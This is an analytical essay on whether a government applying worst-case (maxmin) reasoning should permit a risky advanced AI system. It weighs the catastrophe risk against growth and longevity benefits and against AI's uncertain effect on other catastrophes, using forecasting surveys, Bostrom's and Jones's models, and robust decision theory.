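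Jones's 16% looks more credible than the 0.28% because it has some basis in what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. But it depends on the assumption that AI is certain to deliver 30% growth. For a worst-case reasoner, the argument for investing in safety is also much stronger than the argument for refusal, because safety research is worth funding at a wide range of cut-offs, whereas the case for refusal depends on which cut-off is right.

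### Years of life for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a far more permissive figure by counting only people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive is going to die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

In the simplest version of the argument, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could advance medicine enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when p is below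 about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cut-off would be 33%.

For maxmin, we reverse the calculation and find the smallest gain that would justify a given risk. At a 10% risk, people would have to live an average of at least 40/0.9, or 44.4, years after a successful launch. A guaranteed average gain of about 4.4 years per person would therefore be enough. This corresponds to a b of 0.11, somewhat above the earlier 0.083 because Bostrom's comparison doesn't count any benefit from AI reducing other catastrophes. If AI didn't lengthen lives, it would have to make them about 11% better.

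So for a government that follows maxmin, it matters whether anyone can be confident that AI would give people 4.4 years, and the dispute over whether it could give them 1,400 is irrelevant. The 4.4-year claim is much smaller, but it covers the whole world's population and has to hold on the least favourable assumptions about how well the technology works and how many people get it.

The 97% cut-off depends on how future years are valued, even if the 1,400 years are certain. It is based on every year being equally valuable, which implies that someone with 40 years left should be indifferent between keeping them and a coin toss between 80 years and immediate death. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take that bet. Discounting matters even more. At 3% a year, the rate Bostrom uses as a medium case, the cut-off falls to about 44%, because most of the extra centuries are too distant to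 count for much. Bostrom goes on to build models that include these features and allow for delay, and regards the simple model as showing only when life expectancy goes up.

#### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The most serious objection is that Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to all the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction, leaves the wider perspective to future work, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't accept that defence, arguing that authors are responsible for what they choose to publish first. Häggström also worries that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

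Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for their relatives roughly cancel out, because grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Haggstrom notes that this argument covers only people who are already alive.

Later generations could also enjoy longer lives, so counting them doesn't automatically produce a low cut-off. It can lower the cut-off because they have other ways to get those longer lives. A person of 80 may have no hope of a longer life except from AI that arrives soon, but people born 200 years from now might benefit from two more centuries of ordinary medicine. They could gain very little from launching this particular system now, and they would lose everything if it went wrong.

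Haggstrom also criticizes Bostrom's paper for not addressing consent. In Haggstrom's view, nobody should take such a step without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. If asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most people would probably reject the question outright. The objection is strong, but it concerns who may impose a risk, so it would apply even if everyone agreed on the size of b. A government that accepts the objection needs a procedure for making the decision as well as an estimate of the benefits.

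Average benefits also don't show who gains. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, and argues that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. That argument holds only if the worst off receive the treatments. Bostrom assumes in his model that they do, and sets aside questions such as whether the country that leads in AI would keep most of the gains.

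Bostrom notes in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the calculation doesn't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a certainty that 97% of people do. Very few people would approve a technology that killed most of the world to give the survivors 1,400 years of life. Bostrom replies to critics that the simple model ignores distribution, and that deliberately killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing a risky technology to proceed. Both points are fair, but they confirm that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a risk.

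### Forecasts of economic growth

The value of b depends partly on how much richer AI makes people, and forecasts of that vary widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, members of the public and forecasters with a record of accuracy. The median forecast in every group was US economic growth of about 2.5% a year, somewhat above official projections. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

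According to a summary of the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. At their growth rate, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than at 2.5% growth.

That is a very large amount of money but a fairly small b. Adding one percentage point to growth forever in Jones's main model gives a b of about 0.07 with log utility and 0.015 with risk aversion of 2. The AI experts' forecast adds nearly three points, which gives about 0.2 and 0.03. These conversions are rough, because the forecasts are for total output and Jones's model uses consumption per person. But they suggest that the growth most forecasters expect would not bring b to 0.083 unless extra wealth stays unusually valuable as people get richer.

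Karger and colleagues also review other researchers' forecasts, which vary much more widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

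Acemoglu's estimate would make b at most about 0.005, even if the extra growth never ended. The estimate is for much weaker AI than the kind that might cause a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast for a future system, but small effects from a future system are also hard to rule out. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. A government could therefore learn exactly how capable a system is and still not know how much richer the system would make people.

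Growth also doesn't guarantee that the typical person gains. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. In a model by Anton Korinek, which Karger and colleagues also discuss, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains.

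### Gains that researchers have already measured

AI tools have spread furthest in software development, where a large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

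Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the steps that people still do. AI can write code quickly, but someone has to review it and decide what to release, so the slowest human step limits the total. They also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after launch.

Other estimates are smaller still. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised developers' output of code by 3.6%.

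The benefits of AI in software may still be well above zero. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure quality directly or see the software that companies build for themselves, and future systems may take over the review steps too. But someone setting a lower bound on b can't assume that the public will receive the gain on a task.

Medicine could matter more to b than software does, because longer lives add so much to it. Jones notes that people already use AI to study protein folding, discover drugs and evaluate images. But a tool can help doctors and researchers without extending lives much.

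Bostrom doubts that even systems close to human-level general AI would cut death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long trials and then need more time to reach patients worldwide. A better test for a single disease could save many lives and still add only a tiny fraction of 4.4 years, averaged over everyone alive.

### What a refusal would give up

These results are also difficult to use for setting the guaranteed minimum because the benefit b is the difference that permitting a system makes compared with refusing it. Hospitals already have AI that reads medical images, and programmers already have coding agents. If a government refuses a more powerful system next year, people will keep these tools, which will continue to spread and save time. Their benefits occur under both options, so they are part of the ordinary future that the model values at 1 and add nothing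 to b.

Refusing the new system would forfeit only the benefits that it alone could bring, or that it would bring much sooner. These include the cures and very long lives in Bostrom's argument. Nobody has measured these benefits, so claims about them rest on forecasts and extrapolation. The best evidence is about benefits that people would have even if they refused the system.

The benefits a refusal gives up also depend on how broad it is. A ban on all new AI would stop improvements in medical tools as well as in general-purpose systems. A refusal that covered only the most capable general systems would still let developers build specialised ones for drug discovery or diagnosis. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could come from such specialised AI, or from medical research without AI, and that this would weaken the case for launching superintelligence soon. The more of AI's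 medical benefits a government can get from narrow systems, the smaller b is for the dangerous general system.

A supporter of AI could fairly reply that a minimum of zero is too pessimistic. Existing systems already help with research, and it would be odd if a much more capable one contributed nothing to medicine over several decades. That argument supports a minimum above zero, but not one as high as 0.083, because clinical trials, manufacturing and poor access to health care could each limit what reaches patients, much as human review holds back software releases. Jones remarks that the worlds in which AI overcomes all those obstacles may also be the ones in which it is most dangerous.

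On present evidence, a cautious government has no good grounds for assuming a guaranteed b close to 0.083 for a future general system. It might defend 0.01 or 0.02, which would put the cut-off at around 4%. Under maxmin, it would still refuse if p could be as high as 10%. More than half of that 4% comes from the assumption that AI will halve the risk of other catastrophes. If the guaranteed b were zero, the cut-off would be 2.6%, and all of it would come from that assumption. The model has so far included the assumption as a known fact.

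## Uncertain effects on other catastrophes

The cut-off of about 4% is based on the assumption that AI would halve the risk of other catastrophes. If AI left those risks unchanged, a guaranteed benefit of 0.02 would justify an AI catastrophe risk of only about 2%. If AI increased them by half, the cut-off would fall below zero, and a cautious government would refuse even a system that had no chance of causing a catastrophe itself.

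The verdict therefore depends heavily on the offset share k, and also on the background risk r. To isolate their effects, suppose that AI brings no other benefit (b = 0), that p could be as high as 10%, and that r could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

### When background risk cancels out

Refusing AI is worth 1 − r, so its worst case is now 0.80. Supporters of AI often stress that refusing it is risky too. Bostrom, for example, expects the dangers of doing without superintelligence to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

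That may well be true, but it isn't enough to justify permitting AI. Suppose AI has no effect on other risks, so that k = 0. Permitting is then worth (1 − p)(1 − r), which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at worst, and refusing is the maxmin choice. The background risk lowers the value of both options in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the comparison, even if r is 90%.

The background risk affects the choice only if AI changes that risk. Both options are worth least when r is at the top of its range, 20%, so the worst cases below all use that value.

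| Lowest admissible k | Worst case if permitted | Worst case if refused | Maxmin verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | Permit |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Permit |

The break-even figure of 0.44 comes from setting the two worst cases equal and solving for k:

break-even k = [p/(1 − p)] / [r/(1 − r)],

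with p and r at the top of their ranges. Each bracket is the odds of a catastrophe, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10% risk has odds of 1/9 and a 20% risk has odds of 1/4, and dividing the first by the second gives 4/9, or about 0.44.

| Highest admissible p | r up to 5% | r up to 10% | r up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
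| 10% | Impossible | 1 | 0.44 |

AI can't remove more than all of the background risk, so k can't exceed 1. If the highest admissible p is above the highest admissible r, even a system that ended every other danger would be too risky to permit.

### AI as insurance

Suppose now that AI is certain to remove at least half of the background risk. If r is at most 5%, permitting AI is worth 0.878 at worst and refusing it 0.95, so refusing is the maxmin choice. If new evidence raises the top of the range to 20%, permitting is worth 0.81 at worst and refusing 0.80, so permitting becomes the maxmin choice. The choice changes when the top of the range reaches about 18%. Greater uncertainty about r can therefore make the government's worst-case rule more permissive, whereas raising the top of the range for p can only push the verdict towards refusal.

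AI in this example works like insurance. The government has to accept the chance that AI itself causes a catastrophe, whatever the background risk r turns out to be. In return, AI reduces the background risk by half a percentage point if r is 1% and by ten points if r is 20%, so it is most valuable when the background risk is high.

A government that plans for the worst case can therefore be more willing to permit AI than one that uses averages. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 6% and k is 0.5, and only r is uncertain. A government that uses the middle of the range for r, 10.5%, values refusing at 0.895 and permitting at 0.891, so it refuses. A government that follows maxmin uses the worst value of r, 20%, at which refusing is worth 0.80 and permitting 0.846, so it permits.

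Economists have studied the same effect in climate policy. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, ask how far a policymaker who dislikes ambiguity should cut emissions when climate models disagree. They use a milder relative of maxmin, which scores a level of emissions cuts a by

V(a) = Σ pₘ φ(EUₘ(a)).

Here EUₘ(a) is the expected value of the cuts according to model m, and pₘ is the weight the policymaker gives that model. The function φ rises more and more slowly, so an improvement counts for more under a pessimistic model than under an optimistic one. The more sharply φ bends, the more the pessimistic models influence the choice, up to the extreme case of maxmin, in which only the worst model counts.

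Millner and colleagues assume that further cuts bring diminishing returns under every model. They prove that a policymaker who becomes more averse to ambiguity should cut more if an extra cut always helps most under the models with the lowest expected value, and less if it always helps least under those models. In both cases the policymaker moves towards the policy whose expected value varies least from model to model.

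In one of their examples, the climate either responds to emissions or doesn't. Cutting emissions costs the same in both cases but helps only if the climate responds, which is also the worse case, so aversion to ambiguity favours cuts. They also put some twenty published estimates of climate sensitivity into a standard model of the climate and the economy. The value of cutting emissions again rose with aversion to ambiguity, and the rise was large if damage increased steeply at high temperatures.

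This is good support for precaution on climate change, but it relies on a simplification that would be hard to justify for AI. In a summary for VoxEU, the same economists acknowledge that they left out uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions. They consider this reasonable because the cost is much less uncertain than the benefits. Refusing AI could mean suffering a pandemic or war that AI would have prevented, and nobody can estimate that loss with any precision.

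Lange and Treich (2008) conclude in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* that neither uncertainty nor the prospect of learning more is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today. The effect of each on the best level of emissions depends on the particular costs and benefits over time.

The two kinds of uncertainty can favour opposite choices about AI, because refusing it helps most if p is high, while permitting it helps most if r is high and AI reduces r. Aversion to ambiguity therefore doesn't by itself favour refusal. But if AI makes other risks worse, a high r is another reason to refuse, so the sign of k matters as much as its size.

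### How high the background risk might be

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced one of the most detailed sets of forecasts, from experts on catastrophic risks and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9%.

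Those totals include AI. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.1%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 8 points of other risk for the experts and 7 for the superforecasters. The calculation is rough, partly because the 12% comes from AI specialists rather than from all the experts. Both estimates of other risk are a little above the 5 points from the Institute's 2026 panel, which used the same definition of catastrophe.

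The two groups therefore have similar views of the background risk, but their views of AI lead to opposite conclusions. On the superforecasters' figures, AI would be worth permitting as insurance if it removed about 29% of other risks. On the experts' figures, p is higher than r, so even removing all other risks would not be enough.

Their track records don't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Accuracy over three years is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, but these results give a government no good reason to discard either group's forecasts. A maxmin government that uses both sets of figures refuses, because the experts' 12% sets the worst case for permitting.

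An upper limit of 20% for the background risk is well above the median forecasts in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, though it isn't absurd. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the nuclear risk.

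But a government that considers estimates well above the median for nuclear war has to do the same for AI. The middle 90% of AI researchers' answers ran up to 70%. If p were that high, a background risk of 20% couldn't justify permission even if AI removed all of it. The insurance argument works only if the upper limit on AI risk is lower than the limit on all other risks, and most of the expert figures don't provide such a limit.

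The forecasts are also not very well grounded. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though the organisers paid them for being persuasive. In a related public survey, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the question format probably affected experts and superforecasters less.

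#### Catastrophes that humanity would survive

These forecasts also count disasters that are much less bad than the catastrophe in the model. The model gives a catastrophe a value of 0, which fits extinction or a permanent collapse. A nuclear war that killed 10 million people would be horrific, but it could leave most of the future's value intact.

The insurance argument is weaker if only extinction counts as a catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave median probabilities of extinction by 2100 of 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. The AI estimate is about five times the nuclear one, although their median for a nuclear catastrophe, 4%, was almost twice their median for an AI catastrophe.

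McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes a similar comparison using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe this century, which includes permanent losses of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Ord puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. With his figures for other dangerous technologies and unforeseen human-made risks included, the non-AI risks total about 8%, compared with 10% for AI.

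On those figures too, AI would fail as insurance even if it removed every other risk. In McAleese's breakdown, almost all of the 8% comes from future technologies rather than asteroids or present nuclear arsenals. McAleese therefore thinks the strongest reason to build superintelligence sooner is to control technologies such as synthetic biology, which could one day let small groups cause a disaster. But AI could also help people develop those technologies.

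### Whether AI raises or lowers other risks

Bostrom argues that superintelligence, if it shared human aims, could counter new bioweapons, help countries avoid war and advise them on decisions that affect the whole world. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes existing AI "co-scientists" that can independently handle research tasks such as designing experiments, which used to take teams of experts weeks or months. Better versions of these tools could plausibly speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

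The same report warns that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, though it calls the evidence limited and contested. AI systems can already design proteins that bind to human targets far better than natural ones, and can help make viruses resistant to treatment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the capabilities useful for public health can also be misused. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

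#### Biological risks

Researchers have tried to estimate how much AI could increase other catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

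If that fivefold increase applied to all background risk, k would be −4. In another scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median risk is 1.25%, but it falls to 0.4% if AI companies protect their models against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. An increase from 0.3% to 0.4% corresponds to a k of −0.33.

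Even that comparison slightly overstates AI's benefit. Governments could require screening without permitting any new AI system, and this would probably bring the risk below 0.3%.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how AI could affect the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, that chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar medians, with high uncertainty.

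Both studies cover only epidemics that people cause, and most of those would fall far short of a catastrophe worth 0. The studies examine how AI could add to the danger and don't measure how many epidemics it might stop by helping researchers detect outbreaks or design vaccines, so their figures aren't estimates of k for biological risk as a whole. They do show that k could be negative for human-caused epidemics, which are one of the largest parts of the background risk in Ord's figures.

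#### Cyberattacks and war

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected AI to help cybercriminals more than defenders. The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Losses of either size would fall far short of a catastrophe.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about more serious harm. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related weapons and cyberattacks above 10% over five years, even with practical safeguards. But the study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening civilisation. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence that AI will cause damage than that it will raise the risk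 of a catastrophe worth 0.

The evidence that AI would raise or lower the risk of war is weak. The participants in Williams and colleagues' study who were most worried about nuclear war often mentioned new military technologies, as well as continuing conflicts and weaker arms control. AI might make missile submarines easier to detect, but the median participant didn't think easier detection would change the risk. The published forecasts don't include estimates of how much AI advice or better monitoring might help leaders avoid a war.

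#### What the forecasts imply for k

The Institute's 2026 panel also gives a rough estimate of k for all causes together. Its forecasts leave 5 points for other risks if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the median AI risk is 2%, and AI accounts for about 30% of the median expert's total. That implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points for other risks. In these forecasts, more capable AI doesn't seem to change other risks much, so k is close to zero.

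This inference is fragile. It combines medians that may come from different people, and a world with slow progress still has AI in it. Some forecasters also thought AI was so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, so they may have counted an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe. A government could do the same, but it has to count the pandemic under either p or k, not both.

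### A defensible lower bound on k

The offset share is an average over dangers, weighted by how much each adds to the background risk, so a large benefit for one danger can disappear if AI makes another much worse. To illustrate, the tournament superforecasters' median probabilities of catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear war, 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered pathogens, or 5.8% in all.

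Suppose, generously, that AI halves the risk of nuclear war and ends natural pandemics, but multiplies the risk from engineered pathogens by five. The total becomes 2 + 0 + 4 = 6%, slightly higher than before, and k is about −0.03. If safeguards work well enough that the risk from engineered pathogens rises by only a third, the total falls to about 3.1% and k is 0.47. These multipliers come from forecasts about much smaller epidemics, so the results are only illustrative, but they suggest that the sign of k could depend more on safeguards than on how much AI reduces the other risks.

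Worst-case reasoning has to allow for safeguards failing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a biological AI model whose developers filtered its training data to make it safer. Researchers got round this protection by training the model further on data from 110 viruses that infect humans. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't easily stop others from doing the same.

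A government that permits a system only under strict conditions may have more control over k. If it allowed only vetted laboratories to use a system for vaccine research, for example, it could reasonably expect less misuse than from a general release. That could justify a positive lower bound on k for some biological risks, though it wouldn't show that the system makes war less likely.

The value of k for the next system may also be closer to zero than the most alarming forecasts imply. Most of the experts who expected AI to multiply biological risk thought it wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The danger from that capability, like the benefits of existing AI, remains even if a government refuses a more powerful system, so it counts towards r rather than k.

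On this evidence, no positive k is guaranteed for a general system. A government could defend a best estimate above zero, but its admissible set would have to include zero and probably some negative values. The lowest k would then be far below the 0.44 needed when p could be 10% and r could be 20%. If b = 0 and the lowest k is zero or less, maxmin rules out any system that carries a catastrophe risk of its own.

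Other benefits would then have to make up the difference. Permission would require a guaranteed b of about 0.11 if k could be zero, or about 0.27 if k could be −0.5. A guaranteed benefit of 0.01 or 0.02 is far below both thresholds.

### Protection without the dangerous system

Even a large, certain offset would count in favour of a dangerous system only if the government couldn't get the same protection more safely. Suppose that a general system would cut a 20% background risk to 10%, so that permitting it is worth 0.81 at worst. Refusing is worth 0.80 on the assumption that the full 20% risk remains. If specialised tools for detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines could cut that risk to 12%, refusing would be worth 0.88 at worst and would be the maxmin choice. The same would be true of any alternative that brought the background risk below 19%.

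Policies that don't involve AI could also reduce nuclear risk. Williams and colleagues asked their participants about six of them. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and that reviews of each state's safeguards against accidental or mistaken use would cut it by 20%. The median estimate for all six policies together was a 50% reduction, the same as assumed for AI in the illustrative model.

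McAleese discusses a broader strategy called differential technological development, in which dangerous technologies are slowed down and protective ones are sped up. If governments slowed synthetic biology as well as advanced AI, they could spend longer on AI safety with less danger from engineered pathogens in the meantime. McAleese acknowledges that the international coordination this would require may be hard to achieve.

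That difficulty is the best reply that supporters of a general system have. A policy lowers the background risk only if governments adopt it, and the median nuclear expert gave the communications network and the safeguard reviews a 15% chance of adoption each. With $500 million to promote them, the chances rose only to 25% and 30%. A government that refuses AI because better options exist, but doesn't pursue those options, still faces the original 20% risk.

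Many of the 1,107 biological tools are specialised, but specialised tools can be dangerous too: a program that helps design a vaccine may also help someone redesign a virus. It is also less clear that such tools could replace the diplomatic and strategic advice that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will provide. They look most promising against natural pandemics, where better detection and faster vaccine development could help a great deal without a system capable of causing an AI catastrophe.

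## Which combinations of risk and benefit are possible together

A government that has a separate range for each quantity finds the worst case for permitting AI by combining the highest p with the lowest b and the lowest k. The demanding thresholds for a guaranteed benefit, 0.11 and 0.27, come from that combination. But Jones suggests that AI's greatest dangers and its largest gains may go together. If so, a government that refuses AI because it might carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and bring almost no benefits may be guarding against a combination that cannot occur.

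### One set of ranges, two verdicts

Suppose everyone agrees that the background risk is 5%, so refusing AI is worth 0.95, but nobody knows how capable the AI will be. Powerful AI would be dangerous (p = 10%), but would also make the future 50% better (b = 0.5) and remove most of the other risks (k = 0.8). Weak AI would be nearly harmless (p = 0.5%), bring a small benefit (b = 0.02) and leave other risks unchanged (k = 0).

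Permitting AI is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 1.5, or about 1.34, if it is powerful, and 0.995 × 0.95 × 1.02, or about 0.964, if it is weak. Permitting is better than refusing in both cases, so it is the correct choice under maxmin and any other sensible rule, including the unanimity rule.

Suppose the government also thinks a mixed case is possible, in which AI is as dangerous as powerful AI but only as beneficial as weak AI. Permitting is then worth only 0.872 at worst, so a government that follows maxmin refuses.

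| World | p | b | k | Value of permitting | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Weak AI | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.964 | 0.95 |
| Mixed case | 10% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.95 |

With or without the mixed case, p runs from 0.5% to 10%, b from 0.02 to 0.5 and k from 0 to 0.8. But the verdict depends on which values can occur together, which the ranges don't show.

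*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain probabilities, uses the term "rectangular" for sets in which the probabilities for different situations can vary independently. Two unknown probabilities that can each be anything from 0 to 1 fill a square on a graph. If they have to be equal, only the diagonal is left, though each can still take any value from 0 to 1. In a numerical example in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the same plan guaranteed a reward of 50.26 when the uncertain quantities were linked and 45.75 when they could vary more freely.

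Someone who knows only the ranges can't assume the diagonal. According to *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021), a maxmin chooser in that situation should consider every joint distribution that fits the separate ranges. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) explains that even exact probabilities for each quantity leave a set of possible joint distributions. If p has a 50% chance of being high and b has a 50% chance of being low, the chance that both happen could be anything from zero to 50%.

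Doubt about how two uncertain things are related is a separate kind of ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Correlation*, Epstein and Halevy (2017) offered people bets on two urns, each holding two balls that could be red or black. Players could bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one urn, or on whether balls drawn from both urns would match. Only a bet on matching depends on how the urns are related. Of 129 players, 35 made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain, and 71% of those 35 preferred to bet on one urn. Another 34 chose as if they had a view about whether the colours would match, although the experimenters had told them nothing to support one. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI by assuming, without evidence, that its risks and benefits are related in a particular way.

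### How strong the link has to be

A link between uncertain quantities makes the worst case milder only if it rules out the worst combination. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that supplies two stores, each of which might need up to one unit of goods. If the demands can vary separately, the worst-case cost is 600. If the second store always needs at least half a unit more than the first, they can't both need a full unit, and the cost falls to 450. But if the company knows only that the stores together never need more than one and a half units, the cost stays at 600, because the company has to commit to its shipments in advance and either store could still need a full unit.

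One link Jones suggests is like that limit on total demand. Jones expects an AI capable of producing 10% growth to reduce death rates as well. This connects two benefits, but AI could still be dangerous and bring neither. Only a link between the danger and the benefits can exclude that case.

The link also has to be strong enough to make permitting AI worthwhile. If AI doesn't affect other risks, b must be at least p/(1 − p), which is about 0.02 for a 2% risk and 0.05 for a 5% risk. Weak AI in the example barely meets this threshold, and would miss it if its p were above 2%.

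Maxmin could also refuse AI of intermediate capability, even if more dangerous AI is always more beneficial. Suppose that such AI has a p of 5%, a b of 0.03 and a k of 0.1. It is more dangerous and more useful than weak AI, as Jones's observation would lead us to expect, but permitting it is worth only 0.934. If the danger grows before most of the benefits arrive, maxmin refuses even when the mixed case is excluded.

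### Links that favour caution

AI could also be dangerous and bring only small benefits. Developers in a hurry might skip safety work and release unreliable systems that do little good, while giving attackers new tools before anyone has built defences. With p = 10%, b = 0.02 and k = −0.5, permitting AI is worth 0.849, even less than in the mixed case. Growiec and Prettner give some support to the idea that hurried developers might skip safety work. They argue that competition between AI companies leaves little time for alignment research, which aims to make AI's goals compatible with human flourishing. The small benefit and the increase in other risks are further assumptions.

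Even the link that Jones describes can be a reason for caution if the decision-maker uses averages instead of worst cases. Suppose powerful and weak AI are equally likely. Permitting is then worth 1.150 on average. If the two equally likely possibilities are instead the mixed case and an AI with the benefits of powerful AI and the low risk of weak AI, the averages of p, b and k are the same, but permitting is worth 1.175 on average. The link lowers the average because it makes catastrophe more likely where there is more to lose, but it raises the worst case from 0.872 to 0.964.

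*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds a much stronger effect of this kind. It models a technology that speeds up economic growth but might turn out to be harmful after some industries can no longer give it up. The damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become. A planner who maximises expected value should then adopt the technology more slowly if it grows faster, partly because there is more potential damage to avoid. The abstract of the 2024 published version adds that the damage must also be large, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth can justify faster adoption if the damage is small enough in some industries. The disaster in their model is a continuing economic loss rather than extinction, so the result doesn't carry over directly. It does show that risk and benefit rising together is not enough to justify permission.

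### Why averaging doesn't change the worst case

A government that finds the mixed case far-fetched can't soften its effect by averaging it with more plausible models, because the mixed case itself stays in the admissible set. If the government gives the mixed case and weak AI equal weight, permitting is worth 0.918 under the average, halfway between 0.872 and 0.964, but the lowest value in the set is still 0.872. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so one of the original models always gives the worst case, however many averages the government adds.

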